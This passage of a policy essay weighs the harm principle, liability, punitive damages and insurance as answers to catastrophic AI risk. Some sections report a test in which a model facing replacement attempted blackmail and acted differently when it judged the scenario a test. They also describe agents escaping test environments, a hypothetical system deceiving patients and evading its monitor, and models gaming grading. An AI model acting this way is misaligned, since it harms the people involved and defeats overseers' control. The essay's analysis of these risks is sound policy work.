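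Small risks that fall on many people raise another difficulty. Smith describes a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If imposing a risk violates a right only above some probability between those two figures, he violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that dumping the chemical in the river will harm somebody. A developer whose model slightly endangers everyone on Earth is in the same position as the man who uses the river.

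David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, sets no minimum probability. He thinks people have a right not to have any risk, however small, imposed on them, but that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. For example, someone who suddenly needs a drug to stay alive may take a little from an absent neighbour's large supply.

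McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a 10-unit harm is as bad as a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm, or the certainty of a 1-unit harm. A smaller burden takes less benefit to justify. Making breakfast is enough to justify the risk of using a toaster. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and normally nothing would justify exposing a stranger to heavy radiation.

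This explains why driving is permissible even though it isn't harmless. It also suits liability, because McCarthy argues that a guarantee of full compensation for any injury makes up for the risk, and nobody has to calculate the probability first. But the guarantor must be able to pay, and no AI company could pay full compensation for a catastrophe.

The hardest case for McCarthy is a pair of risks with the same probability and benefit. On Sunday mornings a man drives through the country for pleasure and exposes Jones to a one-in-a-million risk of death. He would get just as much pleasure from firing at Jones with a million-chamber revolver that holds one bullet. Only the drive seems acceptable, and McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in the intention, because endangering Jones is the point of firing the revolver but a side effect of the drive.

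Smith has a good answer. Suppose someone offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he will play the game on his neighbour. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but his action is hardly any better. Nozick suggested that the game differs from ordinary risks because it has no value to society and is not a normal part of life. Smith doubts this too, since making toast would be no more sinister if hardly anyone owned a toaster.

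Smith proposes asking how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If the neighbour died in the revolver game, nobody would ask how such a thing could have happened, because the bullet had to be somewhere, however many revolvers there were. If the neighbour died because someone made toast, people would ask about the wiring, why the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith thinks people have a right against actions that could hurt them without anything abnormal happening. He treats both probability and abnormality as legitimate ways to think about risk.

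The proposal has a drawback, which Smith accepts. If a high fence kept people away from the river, it would be abnormal for any one of them to touch the water. Dumping the chemical might then violate nobody's rights, even if so many people lived downstream that some would probably climb the fence. A legislator could not ignore those people, so abnormality fails as a complete test for public policy. But it does add a useful question about AI. If a system escaped control, would investigators need to find a string of unlikely failures, or would they say that such training tends to produce this result?

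### Feinberg's method, and eight expected deaths

According to Fried, Feinberg said legislators should consider how probable a harm is, how great it would be, and how valuable the risky conduct is to the person engaged in it and to society, rather than apply a fixed probability threshold. A greater harm can justify a restriction at a lower probability, and more valuable conduct can justify running a greater risk. A town might tolerate a football pitch where someone sprains an ankle every week, but close a fireworks store that has a one-in-10,000 chance of blowing up the school next door.

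Fried objects that this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the word "harm" makes no difference. Nearly all conduct might harm someone, so the result depends entirely on the weighing. She is right that legislators must choose among risks to other people this way. But she also accepts that the harm requirement rules out restricting conduct that affects nobody else's interests, which was Mill's main purpose for it.

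The method is harder to apply when the probabilities are tiny. Compare a chemical plant that has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8,000 people in a town with an AI project that has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth:

Plant: 8,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 expected deaths

AI project: 8 billion ÷ 1 billion = 8 expected deaths

If only expected deaths count, a liberal should treat the two cases alike. There are several reasons to treat them differently, and they don't all favour the same side.

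Each person in the town runs a risk a million times greater than anyone runs from the AI project, so each has a much stronger personal complaint. Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court used almost the same figures in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, while a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might well be. Contractualist philosophers hold that a rule must be justifiable to each person separately. Jay Zameska argued in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025) that contractualists therefore cannot accept that risks with equal expected losses should be treated equally.

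On the other side, a disaster from the AI project would leave no survivors to learn from the mistake. A country that built 1,000 such plants would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster, but it could then make the others safer or shut them down. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which is the source of Huemer's enormous numbers.

The quality of the estimates matters too. Engineers can base a figure of one in 1,000 on the record of similar plants, but nobody can test a figure of one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the project's safety calculation contains a mistake, and that the mistake hides a one-in-1,000 danger. That possibility alone adds another one in a billion and doubles the risk. Real calculations contain mistakes far more often than that. A regulator should therefore assume that the real risk is higher when a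 developer claims it is one in a billion. The regulator also has no reason to accept that figure from a critic who gives no evidence for it.

A liberal can reasonably begin by giving the two dangers equal weight, at least when considering only people now alive. But the numbers for one danger deserve more confidence than the numbers for the other.

### The objection that huge stakes would justify anything

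If tiny probabilities count, a government could justify banning almost any activity, even chess software, because almost anyone can describe a way it might end the world. If American regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $80 million, counting only people alive today. With Huemer's 100 trillion future lives, the figure rises to $1 trillion.

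One reply, which also applies to Huemer's argument, is to count only people alive today. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction then amounts to no more than about eight expected deaths. This will not satisfy people who think the worst thing about extinction is that it prevents future generations from existing.

Another reply is to ignore all probabilities below some very low threshold. This raises the river problem again. If 1,000 laboratories each run a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, each may fall below the threshold, but together they run a risk of about one in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths. Any such threshold should therefore apply to the activity as a whole.

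The most convincing reply applies Sunstein's point about precaution, that restricting something is risky too. A ban on chess software might, by some equally fanciful route, prevent the discovery that would have saved humanity. Without evidence about which outcome is more likely, neither gives us a reason to act. To justify a restriction, there must be a mechanism for the harm that people can examine and some sign that it operates. This requirement rules out the chess ban but not restrictions aimed at loss of control, for which people have proposed mechanisms and begun to test them. Most published estimates of that risk are also well above one in a billion.

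### What forecasters and experiments say about loss of control

Some of the most alarming recent forecasts come from people who built the technology. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. In late 2024 he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really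 badly".

These estimates are personal judgments, and Christiano's "high risk" is a description rather than a number. The estimates also concern different events, since a takeover need not kill anyone and things can go very badly without one.

Sceptics are just as confident. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid doing so. Ball leaves scenarios of AI rebellion out of his case for regulation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough, and stay similar enough to other tools, for people to keep control of it with familiar methods. They have also argued that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on.

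Surveys reduce the influence of famous individuals, but they have their own problems. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest in autumn 2023, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about one in seven of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents answered the two questions, and the gap suggests that many had no settled estimate.

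Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried experts tended to know least about such arguments. They might worry more if they knew more, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about the subject.

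Discussion does not seem to resolve this disagreement. The now outdated 0.38% forecast came from participants in a 2022 tournament who had a strong record of predicting other events. The AI specialists in the tournament gave 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, and their forecasts were still far apart at the end.

The experimental evidence is also open to dispute. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where each could read the staff's email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded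 that it was being tested. This suggests that laboratory tests can understate the danger.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and read human motives into the apes' behavior. A model in a story about blackmail may just be continuing the story. This criticism is harder to apply to the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which models reached real outside systems. But people regained control each time, and badly configured tests caused Anthropic's three cases. The incidents are good evidence that models can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model could keep people from stopping it.

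### Whether such a risk can be "definite"

The low end of Hinton's range is 10%, which is 1,000 times LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%. Mill's condition for restriction is "a definite risk of damage." If "definite" means that the odds are known, loss of control does not meet that condition, and the state may not restrict AI to prevent it until the experts agree.

Mill probably called a risk "definite" when there was a specific connection between the conduct and the people it endangered, whether or not the probability of harm was known. Just before he uses the phrase "definite risk", he says that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though he had no idea how often drunken policemen hurt people. That connection is missing when a man drinks at home and sets a poor example. Training a powerful system without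 adequate means of controlling it does have such a connection, because the proposed mechanism links the developer's choices to other people's lives, and parts of it can be tested.

In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that American regulators have no good moral reason to define risk by how often a harm occurs, a habit the benzene decision encouraged. If he is right, regulators can still act on the risk of losing control of AI, though the lack of past takeovers to count makes that risk harder to assess.

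On this reading, loss of control passes Mill's first step, and the disagreement among experts belongs to the second. How much it matters there depends on what the restriction costs. Suppose a set of testing and reporting rules would remove one hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone alive today:

At 0.01%: 8 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 8,000 expected deaths prevented

At 10%: 8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01 = 8 million expected deaths prevented

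At $10 million a life, the rules would be worth up to $80 billion even on the lower figure. LeCun and Hinton could both support them if they believed the rules would work that well. Howell would dispute that assumption because she doubts that officials know which rules reduce the danger. The experts' estimates of the danger don't show which rules would reduce it.

Suppose a long halt to AI development would delay new medicines and so cause a million deaths. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.01%, even a halt that removed the whole risk would save only 800,000 people on average, so it would do more harm than good. If the chance is 10%, a halt would be worthwhile if it removed one part in 800 of the risk. Supporters of a halt therefore have to show that the sceptics' low estimate is wrong, while people who only want developers to test their models and report problems do not.

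## Harms too large or too final for damages to repair

A company that accepted Hinton's estimate of the danger would still have too little financial reason to reduce it, because a company can't lose more than it owns. An injurer is judgment-proof when it couldn't pay the full damages it would owe. Even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is judgment-proof against a disaster that costs trillions.

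### How limited assets weaken liability

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applies his model of care to a firm whose assets, *y*, are smaller than the harm it might do, *h*. If *p(x)* is the probability of harm when the firm spends *x* on care, the firm will choose the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)y*, while the best *x* for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*.

The firm may therefore take too little care, or take up an activity that it should have left alone. Shavell imagines an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

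Ball's example of an $800 billion company and a $5 trillion disaster shows how wide the gap could be for AI. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1%, and some precaution would halve it:

Value to society: 0.5% × $5 trillion = $25 billion

Value to the company: 0.5% × $800 billion = $4 billion

If the precaution costs $10 billion, it would leave society $15 billion better off but the company $6 billion worse off, so the company would refuse to take it. The 1% probability and the $10 billion cost are only illustrative. Whatever the probability, the precaution is worth about six times as much to society as to the company.

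Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent catastrophes. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, thinks the incentive is large but still too small. He assumes that the company would fail after losing $400 billion, since much of its market value is goodwill, and that the disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening. The company's expected loss is then $40 million, out of a total expected loss of $500 million. Its incentive is therefore only 8% of what it should be, but its spending is closer to the right amount because the first dollars spent on safety usually do the most good. In one version of Baker's model, the company spends $13.3 million on safety, more than a third of the $35.2 million that society would want. The remaining risk is still more than 12 times too large.

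These sums cover only the incentive that damages create to prevent harm. They leave out reputation, conscience, and the personal reason an executive has to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability the precaution only makes it less likely to have to pay. Suppose the precaution in Ball's example cost $6 billion. Under strict liability it would save the company $4 billion on average, so the company would refuse. Under negligence, skipping it would mean a 1% chance of losing $800 billion, or $8 billion on average, so the company would take it. If the precaution cost $10 billion, the company would refuse under either rule.

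For the largest harms, a court that knows how careful an AI company should be can get more care from it through negligence than through strict liability. This complicates the argument that strict liability is better because judges lack that knowledge. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on. He argues that negligence is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and accounts better for the benefits risky activities bring to outsiders.

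Shavell ended his paper with a list of remedies, none of which he thought would be enough alone.

| Remedy | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | The premium charges the firm for the harm it can be expected to do | If the insurer can't tell how careful the firm is, the firm has less reason to take care |
| A ban on liability insurance | The firm keeps its own money at stake | It may frighten firms away from useful activities |
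| A minimum level of assets | It keeps out firms with little to lose | It also keeps out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case |
| Liability for parent companies and others connected with the firm | A richer party has a reason to control the firm | That party needs both money and control |
| Safety regulation | The firm must take precautions however little it owns | Regulators must know which precautions to require, and the firm doesn't pay for the risk that remains |
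| Criminal penalties | Prison deters people who have no money to lose | Punishment is expensive |

Some of these remedies would be useless against the largest AI risks. A rule that only companies with $5 trillion in assets may train advanced models would stop every company from training them. Compulsory insurance can even increase the risk. Shavell's utility might have $200 million in assets and be required to carry $1 billion of cover. If its insurer can't see how well it trains its operators, the utility may cut the training, since an accident would no longer cost it anything.

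Compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements and safety regulation also restrict a company before it has harmed anyone. A classical liberal who relies on liability may therefore need a restriction of this kind to make liability work.

### Making near misses expensive

Two proposals try to charge developers for a catastrophe while they can still pay. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the most extreme predictions about AI, but he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if they were right and little damage if they were wrong. His *Foom Liability* considers an AI system that improves itself very fast, acquires different values and escapes its owners' control. This requires so many things to go wrong that Hanson expects many near misses for every disaster. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones,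 they would also work harder to prevent the disaster.

Owners would be strictly liable, as people already are for dynamite and pet tigers, and would have to carry insurance. They would pay damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and legislators choose *M* (more than zero) and *F* (more than one). *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

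- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose a liability scheme adds $1 million to the victims' losses and triples the total for each of eight possible warning signs that was present. If the victims lose $10 million, the AI's owner pays $11 million with no warning signs, $891 million with four and about $72 billion with all eight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said he could see the scheme helping if it applied worldwide.

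The formula is easy to apply but crude, since every sign multiplies the damages by the same amount. An office assistant that books travel and answers email shows two of the signs, because it acts as an agent and does a wide range of tasks. With *F* at 3, its maker would pay nine times the normal damages for a mistake that had nothing to do with escaping control. A legislature could give each sign its own multiplier, but it would then have to judge how dangerous each sign is.

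Gabriel Weil would have courts make that judgment. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Weil imagines a system that has trouble recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the patients, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

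The aim, as *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The award should therefore depend on how likely the smaller incident was. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident its developer could pay for:

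Expected loss from the catastrophe: $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million

Punitive damages needed in the smaller incident: $10 million × 1,000 = $10 billion

Most developers in this position would never pay anything, but the average payment would be $10 million, the right price for the risk. By the same reasoning, $2 billion is the right award in the drug trial only if that failure was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the award should have been $20 billion.

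The judgment-proof problem can return at this point. In Ball's example, a 1% chance of a $5 trillion loss is an expected loss of $50 billion. If a smaller incident that the company could pay for had a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $500 billion, which an $800 billion company might just survive. If the incident had only a 1% chance, they would have to be $5 trillion, which the company could not pay, just as it could not pay for the catastrophe. The proposal works best when catastrophes are very unlikely and smaller incidents are fairly common.

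Weil admits that current law is an obstacle to punitive damages of this kind. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the Tesla case, three state attorneys general are objecting to punitive damages of less than five times the compensation, while the award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules.

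The size of the award would also depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. In the example with invented numbers, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion if the jury put the risk at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, even if nobody writes it down, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a good reason to prefer the jury's estimate to the regulator's, but the jury's estimate may still be inaccurate.

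### Whether smaller incidents come first

Both proposals fail if a catastrophe arrives without warning. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that developers will have too little reason to reduce the larger risk where smaller incidents are unlikely.

The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 are mildly encouraging on this point because they revealed a danger from AI agents before it caused a catastrophe. According to LawAI (2026), Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced serious failures to contain agents at about the same time. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

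But a system that was good at hiding what it was doing might not cause any small incidents. In Weil's drug trial, people discovered the problem because the system deceived them for the sake of that one trial. It could have done more damage by behaving well until it had more power. The near misses that Hanson expects would mostly come from systems that tried to deceive their owners and did it badly, so there may be fewer near misses as systems improve.

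Misuse can also produce near misses that don't lead to a lawsuit. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody died. Two years later the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's subway. If an AI model had helped with the anthrax attack, there would have been no injured person to sue the developer. Incident reporting can deal with a case like this, because a regulator can investigate even when nobody was hurt.

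Smaller incidents must also share causes with the catastrophe. Suppose a developer could halve the number of incidents it must pay damages for, either by setting up its tests properly or by finding out why its agents try to get around controls. If it faces a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion award, either measure saves it $5 million on average. It will choose the cheaper one, even if only the other makes a catastrophe less likely.

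In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that companies might prevent the smaller incidents that serve as warnings without reducing the underlying danger. He proposes higher punitive damages for the kinds of incident whose prevention would most reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would then have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how much that likelihood would fall if such incidents became rarer. Researchers might eventually be able to supply these figures, but at present a jury would be choosing between experts' guesses.

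### What insurers have done

Hanson wants compulsory insurance, and Weil suggests requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Many classical liberals would rather a company did this than a government agency.

Insurers have already tried something similar for computer security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers mostly failed to reduce their customers' risk. Companies didn't have to disclose most attacks, so insurers had little data for setting prices, and that data became misleading when attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

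They also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, because an insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a rival. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often saved nothing on its insurance. Insurers learned little about which safeguards worked when they handled claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record such details, in case the records came up in a lawsuit.

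Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of this to happen again with AI, except for risks such as car crashes, which are common and hard to hide. They fear that insurers will help AI companies avoid liability without making their systems safer. They prefer reporting rules like those in SB 53. Its penalties, capped at $1 million, would do almost nothing to deter a company worth $800 billion, but the reports could give insurers and regulators the data that cyber insurers lacked. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators, like insurers, don't know which safeguards work best.

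EconoFact reports that some insurers have tried to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses and fear the costs could be extremely high. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Ordinary policies probably still cover most of the small accidents that have happened so far, but they almost certainly exclude acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These exclusions would leave a cyberattack on the power grid largely uninsured.

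A company can also buy only so much insurance, about $20 billion by Trout's estimate. By comparison, Lawfare cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Another $20 billion of cover hardly changes the incentives of a company that already has hundreds of billions of dollars to lose, but it matters more for start-ups. In March 2025 Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt most companies like it.

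Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, still thinks insurance could help, mainly by correcting other problems. Founders are often overconfident, companies are racing for market share, and each company gains only part of the benefit of its safety research because rivals can copy it. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialist insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. With only a few customers, the shared insurer could examine each one closely.

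### The nuclear precedent, and other ways to share the loss

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear operators to carry insurance. They now buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that limit the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

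This gives each operator a reason to worry about the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect the operators' insurance premiums. But nuclear plants also have to follow detailed federal rules, so we can't tell from their good safety record what insurance would have achieved alone.

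Weil thinks the Act is a bad model for AI because it makes the public bear the largest losses. This may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. However, unlimited liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay. Japanese law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant might owe, but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover. After the 2011 disaster, compensation came to more than 80 times that amount, and the state had to rescue the company.

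Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that AI companies share the losses more fully. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay, the others would have to cover the rest. He borrows the idea from the associations through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's debts. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals, and might understand their work better than an official could. But a careful company would have to pay for a careless one's disaster, which many liberals would see as punishing someone who had done no wrong. The money might not be enough either, since five companies as rich as the one in Ball's example would have $4 trillion between them, less than the damage Ball imagined.

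Investors could carry part of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand more interest from companies that looked dangerous, so carelessness would cost those companies money. The market for such bonds is only tens of billions of dollars, though, and buyers would need a way to judge the risk. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent checks under a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would give insurers the trustworthy information they lack. The same information would help bond investors judge the risk.

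Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against risks that no private insurer could carry, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. A survey of experts, including the developers, would set the fee. To discourage lying, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Like apocalypse insurance, the scheme collects money before the disaster, but the money goes to the state instead of the people in danger. The scheme also depends on experts agreeing more than they have so far about how likely a catastrophe is.

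### The case for regulation, and Weil's reply

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024) would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to choose one. They give the judgment-proof problem as one reason, and add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for an enormous harm because they think it unfair to make one defendant pay for everything.

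They also worry that liability depends on companies judging their own risks correctly. Suppose ten developers build equally dangerous models, and nine of them see the danger and hold back. The tenth wrongly believes its model is safe, so the threat of damages doesn't deter it, and it releases first. A rule that requires every developer to test its models applies to the tenth company whatever it believes.

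Negligence liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that investigates whether its model could help make a weapon creates documents that a victim's lawyer may later use against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require such investigations, or treat them as evidence that the developer was careful. Courts also develop the law slowly, because cases can take years and most settle.

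Weil replied with *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He argues that liability's incentive to do more than the rules require matters especially for AI, because established safety practices are not good enough and companies need to discover better ones. Courts are slow, but legislatures could write strict liability and punitive damages into law now. Companies respond to what they expect to pay, so these laws could change their behavior before anyone had won a case.

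Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers. A developer that believed its model was safe would still have to convince an insurer, or persuade investors to put up enough money to cover the risk. If it could do neither, it could not release the model. Weil admits that this is partly a restriction imposed before any harm occurs.

The insurance requirement may be a severe restriction. If a developer had to insure against a $5 trillion loss when insurers will sell at most $20 billion of cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. If it had to insure only the first $20 billion, an $800 billion company could comply and still be unable to pay most of the damages. An insurer that could prevent a release by refusing cover would also have the same power over developers as a licensing authority, without answering to voters. A classical liberal might still prefer insurers,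 since a rejected developer could try another one and each would lose money by turning away safe customers. Trout's single specialist insurer would remove that competition.

On the largest harms, the two sides disagree less than the title of Weil's article suggests. Weil accepts some direct regulation, for example to protect models from theft by foreign governments, and van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep liability after regulation arrives. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more persuasive about catastrophes that give no warning, because courts would have no smaller case in which to charge for the risk. Weil's argument is stronger for dangerous systems that are likely to fail in small ways first, provided legislators change the rules on punitive damages.

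### Harm that nobody can undo

Damages can pay to replace a burned house, but no amount of money can compensate someone who died in the fire. The law still relies on damages for many fatal accidents, partly because the prospect of paying makes people more careful and because those who survive can learn from each accident. Damages could not work this way for human extinction, because no one would be left to pay, sue or learn from it.

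The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that irreversibility can justify waiting even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. They considered whether to develop a natural area whose value was uncertain. Flooding a valley for a dam is permanent, but people who wait a year can still build the dam later. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open is worth something in itself.

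Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth 500. A year of testing would show which, but would lose a tenth of the benefits:

Release now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Test for a year, then release only if safe: 0.9 × 90 = 81

Releasing the system now is better than never releasing it, but waiting is about twice as good as releasing it now. If people could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done damage worth only 5, releasing it now would be worth 89.5, and there would be no reason to wait. Releasing it now would also be better if the tests revealed nothing, because waiting would then be worth only 31. The developer would face the same gamble a year later with smaller benefits.

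Irreversible damage therefore justifies a delay only when people will use the time to learn something, so an open-ended pause with no research programme is hard to justify on this ground. Where a model's abilities come to light only in use, as Howell says some do, releasing it to a few hundred customers might teach its developer more than another year in the laboratory. The argument for testing first is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

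Cass Sunstein, who rejects precaution as a general rule, defended a narrower version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He thinks it can be worth paying extra to avoid an irreversible harm while we learn more, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares later. But he warns that "irreversible" is too broad a test by itself, because every death is irreversible and so, in a sense, is the loss of an afternoon. The harm must also be serious, and precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses.

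Delaying advanced AI can also do irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths as soon as it arrived, 600,000 more people would die during a one-year delay. As with a longer halt, whether the delay would prevent more deaths among living people than it allowed depends on how much it reduced the risk of extinction.

Nick Bostrom justified far longer delays in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by counting future people. He estimated that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the universe will remain habitable for far longer. But he accepted that speed matters much more to anyone who counts only existing people, since all of them would die during a long delay. The harm principle may not protect people who are never born, so it supports a delay of months for a particular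 test better than a halt lasting decades.

A restriction may also be hard to reverse. Officials who gain the power to delay AI systems may keep it after the danger has passed, and companies that have already complied may want the rule to stay because it keeps out new competitors. A legislature can reduce this risk by giving each delay an expiry date and requiring the regulator to publish the test results before asking for more time.

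## Harm done by someone else who uses the model

If a company sells access to an AI model or publishes it for anyone to download, a stranger can use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The harm principle clearly lets the state stop the stranger. Whether it also lets the state restrict the company, which intended no harm, depends on an ambiguity in Mill's wording that scholars have debated since the 1970s.

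### Two readings of Mill

On the harm-causation reading, Mill allows interference only with conduct that itself causes, or tends to cause, harm to others. On the harm-prevention reading, he allows interference with any conduct if interfering prevents harm to others, no matter who would have caused it.

In *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, Duff and Marshall (2015) find both ideas in the same paragraph of *On Liberty*. The two ideas lead to different conclusions about strict limits on speed and on drinking before driving, which prevent deaths but also catch some drivers whose conduct was harmless.

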